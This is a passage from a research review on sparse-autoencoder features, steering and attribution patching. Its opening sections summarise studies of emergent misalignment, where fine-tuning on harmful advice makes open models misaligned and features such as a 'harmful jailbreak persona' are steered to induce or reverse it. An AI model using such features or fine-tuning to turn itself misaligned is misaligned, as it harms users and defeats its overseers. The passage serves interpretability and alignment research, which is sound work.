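Even so, attribution produced stronger candidates for the same number of steering tests. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect its advantage to grow when fine-tuning covers a wider range of behaviours, because more features will then change for reasons unrelated to the problem.

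### Replications in open models

Vetter and colleagues controlled for the subject of the training data in the activation screen. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful answers about medicine, law or security and another on good answers in the same field, then subtracted the second copy's activations from the first's.

The researchers read descriptions of what activates each of the 200 features that shifted most in each direction and field, and picked 25 to 39 features per model that seemed relevant to misalignment, such as features for jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. A feature passed if steering with it made an aligned model misaligned while no more than 10% of the model's answers were incoherent. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same top 200. The "best rate" in the table is the highest share of misaligned answers that a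 feature produced within the 10% limit.

| Model | Hand-picked features | Passed | Average best rate, hand-picked | Average best rate, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Of the 126 hand-picked features, 25 (about 20%) passed. Some had very large effects. A "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning that model on harmful data had never produced more than 35%. An earlier search that selected features by a different method had already found three of the four Llama features that passed, and one of the Qwen features.

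The random features almost never worked. They averaged 0.06% over 50 features, so none can have reached 4%. A large activation difference was therefore weak evidence of a cause by itself, and finding the right candidates depended heavily on reading the descriptions. This second quick screen can also miss features, and Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked some whose descriptions did not sound related to misalignment.

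Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between a feature's rank by activation shift and its steering effect. In the GPT-4o results, the strongest features tended to rank high, but the difference may come from which features each study compared. Wang and colleagues' ranks ran from 1 to 1,000, while Vetter and colleagues compared hand-picked features from the top 200. A real relationship is harder to detect over such a short range, especially when the features were chosen for another reason. The random features also came from the top 200, so the experiment can't show how much better that group is for steering than the rest of the dictionary. To find out, researchers would have to steer with random features from outside the top 200.

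OpenAI's finding about features that fall did hold in the open models. Adding back a Llama feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, adding back a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%. However, the features that were best at making Qwen and Gemma 2 misaligned failed to realign the misaligned versions of those models across the three fields.

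Vetter and colleagues then tried to increase the causal features' activation by training instead of steering. For each of 23 features that had induced misalignment, they searched a million web documents for the 1,000 that activated it most and fine-tuned the model on them. The feature's average activation rose in 21 cases, and in 8 it was among the 200 features that rose most. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents produced no coherent misaligned answers in the models they tested for misalignment. When they first had a language model clean up the text while keeping its content and tone, the highest misalignment rate in any fine-tuned model was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent.

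Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents worked better, reaching 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. The documents may not have raised the features enough, or the models may have needed the question-and-answer format to apply what they had learned. In either case, a feature known to cause a behaviour can rise noticeably without producing it.

### Features that correlate with correct answers

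*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* tests features that correlate with a different outcome, how well a model answers multiple-choice questions. Its target is residual correctness, which is the ideal probability of an option minus the probability the model gives it. The residual is 0.3 if the model gives the correct option 70%, and −0.2 if it gives a wrong option 20%. A feature that is active whenever the model is too unsure of a correct answer correlates positively with this target.

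The study ablated 300 SAE features one at a time and measured the change in expected calibration error. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by the model's confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A group with 80% average confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points. Ablating a feature changed the error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points, and the middle half of the changes ran from about −0.005 to +0.028 points. The effect was therefore tiny for at least half the features, which the average alone could not show because large increases and decreases can cancel out.

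The study's description of its screen isn't fully consistent. It reports selecting the 300 features by activation frequency and correlation with residual correctness in one place, and by correlation and activation magnitude in another. The appendix describes both a correlation score and a magnitude score based on a probe. It is therefore hard to tell exactly which screen failed.

Steering with the 50 to 300 features that had performed best under ablation, used together, did not improve accuracy or calibration and often made them worse. With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 percentage points and calibration error rose by 0.14. This is surprising because the features had been chosen by a causal test. One likely reason is that effects this small are hard to tell apart from noise, in which case most of the top-ranked features would have ranked highly by chance.

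The same study tested CorrSteer, Cho and colleagues' method of steering with features that correlate with success, on DeepSeek 7B. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 51.0%, and calibration error fell from 22.12% to 22.01%, which is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of how CorrSteer performs elsewhere, because the study tested it on only one model and one benchmark and was proposing a rival method.

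CORAL's own method trains a small network to predict residual correctness from the whole activation vector. On the same test, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy to about 54% and cut its calibration error to 6.2%. The study concludes that information about correctness is spread over many features and that single features capture too little of it. That may be right, but the network's success isn't causal evidence that the model uses this information to choose an answer. According to its formula, CORAL leaves the activations alone and adds the network's predictions to the probabilities of the answer options after the model has produced them. The result shows only that a trained network can read information about correctness from the activations.

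### Choosing features as a set

Researchers often steer with many features at once, and the best individual candidates may not make the best set. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* examines this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge, changing the sentiment of a text, and making text less toxic. It ranks features with four existing methods, which respectively use the difference in average activation, the difference in how often a feature fires, a combination of the two, and mutual information.

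The first experiment used between 100 and 1,500 features for steering. As the number increased, success usually rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. At some point the useless and harmful features outweighed the useful ones. If every feature near the top of the ranking were helpful, adding more should have kept improving the result.

A second experiment kept the top 50 features from a top-100 list and replaced the other 50 with features drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 such draws, some of the mixed sets steered better than the original top 100. This is fairly weak evidence against the ranking, because a few of the 32 sets would probably do better by chance even if every feature in that range were equally good. The result does suggest that the order around rank 100 matters little.

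The study's explanation is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features with similar directions. For example, an SAE might have separate features for insults in formal and informal writing. If the researcher's texts are mostly informal, the formal feature will get a low score, although steering with it might reduce toxicity just as well. The study's evidence is that similarity to a trained probe's direction falls quickly with rank, but a few low-ranked features are still very similar to it.

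Neighbour-integrated selection is meant to recover these features. It starts from a high-ranked feature, adds the features with the most similar directions from a wider pool, and repeats until the set is full. Neighbours get less weight the less they resemble the features already in the set. This raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, ranking method and task, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. Top-k selection from the plain rankings had already raised success by 6 to 32 points over the unsteered models, so for these tasks it was suboptimal but produced most of the improvement.

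### Why the outcomes differ

Fine-tuning can make a feature more active because the feature promotes the behaviour being trained. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o's activations and measured the model's loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct-advice ones. Since training lowers the loss, training on bad advice will tend to make this feature more active. Ranking features by activation difference therefore gives some information about their causal effects. But the ranking also includes many features that changed for other reasons, which would explain why random picks from Vetter and colleagues' top 200 did so poorly.

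In an unaltered model, a feature can correlate with correct answers without helping to cause them. For example, a feature for simple arithmetic might be active mostly on easy questions, which the model usually gets right. It would then correlate with success even if later layers didn't use it.

The behaviours also probably differ in how many parts of the model they involve. A hostile or sarcastic character is a style that can affect every answer in much the same way, so one direction may be enough to produce it, whereas answering questions correctly requires thousands of unrelated facts and skills. CORAL's analysis of DeepSeek is consistent with this. Its predictions of residual correctness kept improving as it used more dimensions of the activations, up to the 100 it tried. When it trained separate probes on the model's 960 attention heads, it needed 526 of them to account for 80% of the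 total predictive signal. These results don't suggest that a single feature represents correctness, though they measure prediction, not causation, and even the best predictions explained less than a tenth of the variation.

Some of the contrast may come from differences between the tests. Wang and colleagues added a large, fixed amount of one direction to every token, whereas CORAL's ablation removes only what a feature contributes on the questions where it is active. If a feature is active on 1% of questions, and removing it changes the calibration error on those by one percentage point, the overall error changes by roughly 0.01 percentage points. That is close to the average change CORAL reports, so a feature could matter on a few questions and still look negligible. CORAL's steering test has the same limitation, because it scales each direction by the feature's current activation, so it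 does nothing where the feature is inactive.

CorrSteer's failure on DeepSeek makes it less likely that the choice of test explains the whole gap between the two lines of work. Researchers could separate the explanations by swapping the tests, ablating the persona features one at a time in the misaligned models and adding a fixed amount of each correctness feature to every token in DeepSeek. If ablating single persona features also had negligible effects, the validation method would explain more of the gap than the behaviour or the screen.

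## How well do gradient estimates rank the components that matter?

Attribution patching often ranks components well even when its estimates of their effect sizes are badly wrong. Most of the components it misses have a large true effect but an estimate close to zero. Researchers have found several causes of these misses and proposed fixes, but the fixes improve the estimates more reliably than they improve the ranking.

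Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching. The estimate is the change in a component's activation between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the output measure. Kramár and colleagues then patch the components one at a time, in descending order of absolute estimate, and record the true effects. With several prompt pairs, they take absolute values before averaging so that positive and negative estimates for the same component don't cancel out. This can rank a component too high, but the only consequence is an unnecessary patch.

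### Poor estimates, usable shortlists

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the estimate to find circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out a particular task. They applied it to edges, the connections through which one attention head or layer feeds another. The existing method, ACDC, patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. Syed and colleagues instead used the gradient to score every edge and kept the top k.

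Gradient scores were compared with ACDC on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. In the first, indirect-object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other two were completing the documentation of a Python function and naming a year later than a given one. Across all possible cut-offs, the gradient scores recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two tasks, and one version of ACDC did better on the remaining task.

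The estimates themselves were poor. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues measured the true effects by patching the edges, then plotted them against the estimates. The R² was 0.27, so a straight line fitted to the plot explained 27% of the variation in the true effects. The line's slope was 0.53, so a typical effect was about half as large as its estimate. To see why, they moved one badly overestimated edge gradually from its original activation to the patched one. The effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient estimate, which extends the initial slope in a straight line, was too large.

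Estimates that are all twice too large still put the components in the right order. A low R² can also come from a few extreme errors that do the shortlist no harm, as in this invented example:

| Component | True effect | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The R² is only 0.25, mostly because of C, but A, B and C have both the three largest estimates and the three largest effects. A researcher who patches three components therefore finds all three and measures their true effects. If the estimate for A were 0.05, A would rank last and the researcher would miss the most important component. Large underestimates can therefore do much more harm in screening than large overestimates.

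Syed and colleagues also used different standards for the two results, calculating the R² against measured effects but judging the circuits against ones that people had found by hand, which they admit are imperfect. The circuit comparison therefore doesn't show that gradient scores find the edges with the largest measured effects. It does support combining the methods, because running ACDC only on the edges that survived the gradient screen gave a better result than the screen alone.

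They also point out that gradient estimates can't rank components when researchers measure a patch's effect, as they often do, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after it. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero and every component gets an estimate of zero.

### Two causes of false negatives

Kramár and colleagues compared the ranking with measured effects in open Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two common reasons why a component with a large effect gets a tiny estimate. They added a fix for each to attribution patching and called the result AtP*.

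Gradient estimates can greatly understate the effect of patching a query or key when attention is saturated. An attention head turns its query–key scores into weights with the softmax function, which flattens out when one score is far above the others. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by 8, giving it a weight of 0.9997. Patching its key lowers its score by 10, which puts it 2 below the other and cuts its weight to 0.12. The softmax slope at the starting point is only about 0.0003, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.003. The true drop is 0.88, more than 250 times as large.

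To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example, they would multiply the true change in weight, −0.88, by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. To recompute the softmax for patched queries, they combine the queries from one prompt with the keys from the other. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two forward passes. On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, it accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

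Cancellation can affect any component that influences the output by several routes. Suppose a neuron adds 1.00 to the output directly and subtracts 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because the pass that drops the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through only one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.01. The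 result is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the neuron's estimate is ten times higher than before, which moves it up the list.

Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons whose rank GradDrop had raised dramatically. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

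### What the ranking saves

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes each needed to find the K most important components. By this measure, attribution patching came closer to a perfect ranking than every alternative they tried, and AtP* came closer still. Most of the alternatives patch many components at once and infer from the group results which ones matter. They beat patching components in random order, but they assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

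Requiring all K components is a harsh test of a ranking. If 99 of the 100 most important components are among the first 150 on the list and the last is in place 50,000, the researcher needs 50,000 patches to find all 100 but at most 150 to find 90. When Kramár and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90%, they found that only a small minority of important components were badly ranked. A researcher who wants most of the important components can therefore stop early, but the ranking helps much less if they must be sure of missing none.

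GradDrop takes more compute than the softmax repair because it adds a backward pass for every layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. On single prompt pairs, it found components that the plain estimate missed. It helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation rarely affects the same component on all of them. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for a single pair, but for many pairs they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and the unmodified estimate for neurons. Neither repair guarantees finding every component that matters, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a limit on the largest effect still missing.

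Measuring every true effect takes a lot of compute, so this evidence comes from only five prompt sets. Three were single prompt pairs, and Kramár and colleagues chose two of those because they expected a clear mechanism behind the answer. The ranking was only somewhat worse on the third pair, two unrelated snippets of ordinary text. The researchers didn't check how close the estimates came to the true effect sizes, since patching measures those anyway. They expect the method to work better on small components such as neurons than on whole layers, because nonlinear effects can matter more when the activations change more.

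### Ranking SAE features

By that reasoning, gradient estimates should work well for SAE features, since each feature contributes only a small part of the activation vector. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the estimates were accurate for features in most of the model, but that the gradient underestimated the true effects in the first MLP layer (the part of a layer that contains its neurons) and at the earliest points of the running activation vector. A screen that uses the plain gradient could therefore miss early features, which in these models tend to process specific words.

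Marks and colleagues corrected for this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between the two activations. This follows a curved response better than a single gradient can. It also takes more compute, because a component and another one downstream of it need separate calculations. The compute grows with the number of points and the depth of the model.

They tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each pair of prompts differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural ("The teacher" and "The teachers"), and the output measure is how strongly the model prefers one verb form over the other. They estimated a score for every feature, averaged the scores over examples and kept the features above a threshold. They also treated the SAE's error as a component that could be included in the circuit.

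The validation then covered the whole selection at once. Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the average output measure and "empty" means that every component has its average value. On examples not used in the selection, about 100 components accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 components to reach half.

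The screen clearly found features that matter as a group, but faithfulness is weak evidence of how well it ranked individual features. A circuit can score well while including features that do nothing, and Marks and colleagues didn't compare theirs with a circuit built from measured effects. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because the test examples contained different words, and that third includes the early layers, where the gradient is least accurate. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the SAE errors in the running activation vector from the circuit, so some of what the model uses for this task lies outside the features and can't be found by ranking them.

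### Correcting for curvature

The gradient describes the model's response at one point, and the response may bend on the way to the patched activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the bend and add it to the score:

true effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, g is the gradient of the output measure, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The first term is the usual estimate and the second is the correction. Computing H in full would be impractical, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly.

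Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from the layers after the patched component. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole path to the output. The whole-path curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than the uncorrected estimate.

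Even whole-path curvature helps little when the starting point is flat. In the attention example above, the gradient estimate of the drop in attention weight is 0.003, and adding the curvature term raises it to only 0.02, while the true drop is 0.88. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version handles such cases better by dividing the change into equal steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each one. With five steps, it estimates the drop at 0.95.

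They tested the correction on attention heads. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
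| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Pythia-410M, the patches changed the activations so much that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual completion, the errors stayed large in all five models, at 32% to 64% after five steps. Integrated gradients also had an error of about 41% on Gemma-2-2B after ten steps. These results are puzzling because both estimates should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller. Either the response is too sharply curved for five or ten steps to capture, or something other than curvature causes much of the error.

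Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag unreliable estimates. Their reliability score divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate, so a score near 1 means that the correction could double the estimate or cancel it. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those were that far off. They propose screening every component and correcting only the flagged estimates. But the score already contains the curvature term, so a researcher who has computed it has everything needed for the one-step correction. Flagging seems more useful for choosing which components to give a multi-step correction or an actual patch.

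The correction helped the ranking much less than it helped the estimates. In GPT-2, one attention head that responds to repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction moved the head up to 12th, and the estimated top 20 then included all 20 of the most important heads, up from 19.

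The one-step correction barely changed the overall rankings. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of components two lists put in the same order, changed by no more than 0.015 on any of six tasks in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Gemma-2-2B. Zhang and Wang also scored how well each method ranked the top of the list. For the top five, the correction improved this score on one task, left it the same on two and lowered it on three. One of those three was the Pythia task with overshooting, but on the other two the score fell even though the estimates for the top heads had become more accurate. The measures don't fully agree, since on one of those two tasks the average overlap between the estimated and true top five rose from 76% to 80%.

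A small test suggests that gradient estimates may already rank SAE features nearly correctly. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 features at each of two layers in GPT-2, again on the indirect-object task. The plain gradient estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. The correction cut the remaining error by more than 80%, but errors that small could hardly have changed which features ranked first. The test covered one task in one small model, and both layers were well past the early ones that caused trouble for Marks and colleagues. It also covered only patching, which moves a feature between two values that it takes on real text. Steering with a large fixed strength can push activations much further, so an estimate that predicts the effects of patching almost perfectly may predict those of steering poorly.

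### Splitting the budget between verifying and correcting

A curvature correction is worthwhile only if it takes less time than patching the component. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and found that one Hessian product took about as long as 15 patches. Part of that gap arises because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. On Gemma-2-9B neurons, though, correcting 256 estimates per layer took 18.7 seconds and left an error of 1.32%, while patching the components with the largest estimates took 2.6 seconds and left 1.29%. (The error here is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects.)

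Their alternative, Guided-AP, uses some of the patches to learn how the gradient goes wrong. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a pilot sample of 64 components, spread evenly over the range from small to large estimates, and take the median error:

corrected estimate = gradient estimate + median error in the pilot sample

They add this median to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining 192 of the 256 patches allowed per layer to check the largest estimates.

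The comparison method patched only the components with the largest estimates. At the same running time, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on the indirect-object task, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. Each of the three layers that Zhang and colleagues tested in Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, so the patches covered less than 2% of them. The pilot sample has to be representative, because when they calculated the median from the components with the largest estimates instead, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

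Recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect with both methods, so the more accurate estimates gave no better shortlist. The single-prompt correction could hardly have improved it, because adding the same number to every unchecked estimate preserves their order by signed value. In a ranking by absolute size, it can swap only components with opposite signs and similar sizes, or ones close to zero. The pilot helps a researcher who wants the size of every effect, but it uses 64 patches that could have gone to the top-ranked components. A researcher who wants only the largest effects would do better to use those patches further down the ranking.

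Guided-AP can learn a separate correction for each component when it has many prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 patches across 50 calibration prompts, then corrected each attention head's average estimate on 100 new prompts without further patching. This cut the error in the average effects on factual completion by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's error on the indirect-object task by 52%. They had chosen heads with large estimates for the calibration patches, so the errors they measured may not have been typical, even for the same head on other prompts. None of these corrections clearly improved recall of the ten largest average effects.

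Guided-AP can also use the calibration data to choose which heads to patch on new prompts. It picks the heads whose estimates are likely to be furthest off, which aren't always those with the largest effects. If the aim is to reduce error, there is no need to patch a head whose large effect is already estimated accurately, but a researcher validating candidates would still want to patch it. On the indirect-object task, some settings with 16 patches per prompt lowered recall of the top ten by 3 to 7 percentage points. In another case, a variant that learns from curvature instead of patches reduced the average error by 11%, but recall fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

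Learning which heads to patch is also worthwhile only in analyses of many prompts. Zhang and colleagues projected the compute needed for 1,000 prompts and found that simply patching the heads with the largest estimates did better in 108 of 120 comparisons, with neither method clearly better in the other 12. Even at 10,000 prompts the results were mixed. With 16 patches per prompt, Guided-AP's error on Qwen3-8B was 12% lower than the simple method's on the indirect-object task and 20% higher on factual completion.

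Zhang and colleagues leave tests on sparse features to future work. To use the single-prompt correction in such tests, a researcher would have to draw the pilot sample only from features whose activation differs between the two prompts. Most SAE features are inactive on both prompts, so their true effects and their gradient estimates are both zero. A pilot sample from the whole dictionary would consist mostly of these features, so its median error would be zero.

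## Can a feature's own statistics predict how it will steer?

A feature's weights and activations partly indicate how it will steer, but the most informative statistic varies between models. Steering with the feature once on a short prompt is a more direct test and still takes little compute. Both methods can help a researcher judge whether steering will work at all, how strong it must be and what else it will disturb, but not whether the feature matters for a particular behaviour.

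### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. In Gemma 2, they found a layer-8 feature active on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, steering with a layer-22 feature for hair at the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

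Arad and colleagues measure each role with a score. Both scores start from the feature's characteristic tokens, the 20 that its decoder direction promotes most directly. For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each on which it is most active:

input score = share of these most active tokens that are also characteristic tokens

If 41 of 50 sentences have their peak on a characteristic token, the input score is 0.82.

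For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature on the prompt. They then find the characteristic token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next word, and combine its rank r with its probability p:

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

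where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has about 256,000, so the factor in brackets is above 0.99 for any token in the top 2,000. The score is therefore close to the probability of the most likely characteristic token. Without steering, that probability is nearly zero on a neutral prompt, so one steered forward pass is enough.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both, and those tended to steer towards words that often accompany the concept. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Researchers who choose features by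 reading the texts that activate them will therefore often choose ones that detect a concept but can't produce it.

### One forward pass per feature

The output score requires an intervention on every candidate feature, so it sits between model-free screening and full validation, though the compute it needs is much closer to that of screening. The prompt has about five tokens, so scoring a dictionary of 131,072 features requires processing about 650,000 tokens. Validating a single feature with 240 answers of 300 tokens each requires generating 72,000 tokens, so scoring the whole dictionary takes about as many tokens as validating nine features.

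Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by steering with their sampled features on 50 sentence openings and counting the characteristic tokens in each short continuation. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Some of this gain came from leaving out early layers, since features from later layers averaged about 0.8 without any filter. The test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the outcome depend on the same 20 tokens.

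*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test. It steers a model towards a concept while the model answers ordinary instructions. A language model then gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. The table gives average scores for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

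| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered features with the originally published scores. Their rerun scored higher than the published results even without filtering, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the ratings are unstable. Filtering multiplied the rerun's score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

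Filtering out a feature also removes a concept from the SAE's average, because each concept in this test is the description of one SAE feature. The LoRA and prompting scores still cover every concept, including those the SAE could not produce. The filtered features' near tie with LoRA is therefore weak evidence of how well an SAE would do on a concept that the researcher had chosen in advance.

Filtering also improves steering in other SAEs. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and applied the output score to 100 features from each. The average steering score rose by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8, from 0.133 to 0.233 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.292 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.255 in Gemma-2-9B.

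Wang, Hu and colleagues also propose an alternative that doesn't need characteristic tokens. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the average negative log-probability of the model's k most likely next tokens, and selects the features with the largest changes in either direction. This raised the steering scores to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289, which is 13% to 41% higher than selecting by output score. They report an average improvement of 52.52%, which doesn't follow from these figures, though it could be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs. They also steered with several tiers of features and kept the best tier for each SAE, so part of the advantage may come from choosing after seeing the results.

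The output score suits concepts with their own vocabulary, such as hair. Harmful advice has no such vocabulary, so a feature could promote it through later layers without making any particular word more likely after "In my experience,". Middle-layer features in Gemma had low output scores, so a strict cut-off might have discarded the persona features that strongly steered GPT-4o, which also came from a middle layer.

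### The dispute over AxBench

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs are not competitive for steering. Much of the argument since then has been about how they chose the features. They used a language model's description of the texts that activate each feature as its concept, then tested whether steering with the feature would put that concept into the steered model's answers. Arad and colleagues point out that an input feature would fail this test even if its description were accurate.

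Wu and colleagues also tried using labelled data to choose features. For each concept, they had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept, and they picked the feature whose peak activation best separated the two halves, as measured by AUROC. Steering with these features scored 0.186 and 0.143 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, practically the same as steering with the original features.

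In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) nevertheless got much better results from a screen that also relies on detection. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, where users tag each post with its topics. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the feature predicts the tag. They used a version of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable. This version heavily penalizes features for being active on posts without the tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score above 0.001, then took the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each site.

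Jørgensen and Hansen's validation was thorough by the standards of this literature. They steered with each feature at 20 strengths on 20 instructions, producing 400 answers per pair, or 20,000 for 50 pairs. They chose the best strength for each pair on some of the instructions and scored it on the others. On several sites, the selected features scored about as well as the LoRA result that Wu and colleagues published. Prompting still scored higher overall, but most of the gap disappeared on the concept rating alone. They tuned the method without using layer 17 or four of the sites, so the result is less likely to depend on the settings they chose.

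Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. The selected features also steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen used the original descriptions of both groups, so better labels can't fully explain the advantage. They were surprised that a correlation-based screen found so many features with the right causal effect.

One likely reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the concepts as well as the features. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, however badly the SAE represented it. Jørgensen and Hansen compared all features with all tags and kept the 50 closest matches, so they didn't test topics that lacked a good feature. Their result is evidence of high precision among the closest matches. A researcher looking for the feature behind a particular behaviour has the same task as Wu and colleagues, who found that the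 best detector was no better than the feature they already had.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA on their tags, which are simpler than the original concepts. Prompting improved with the simpler tags, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that Wu and colleagues used a single steering strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they call the paper a partial rebuttal. They make a good case that the published scores understated what well-chosen features can do, but they don't overturn the finding that prompting works better.

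### Does an interpretable feature steer better?

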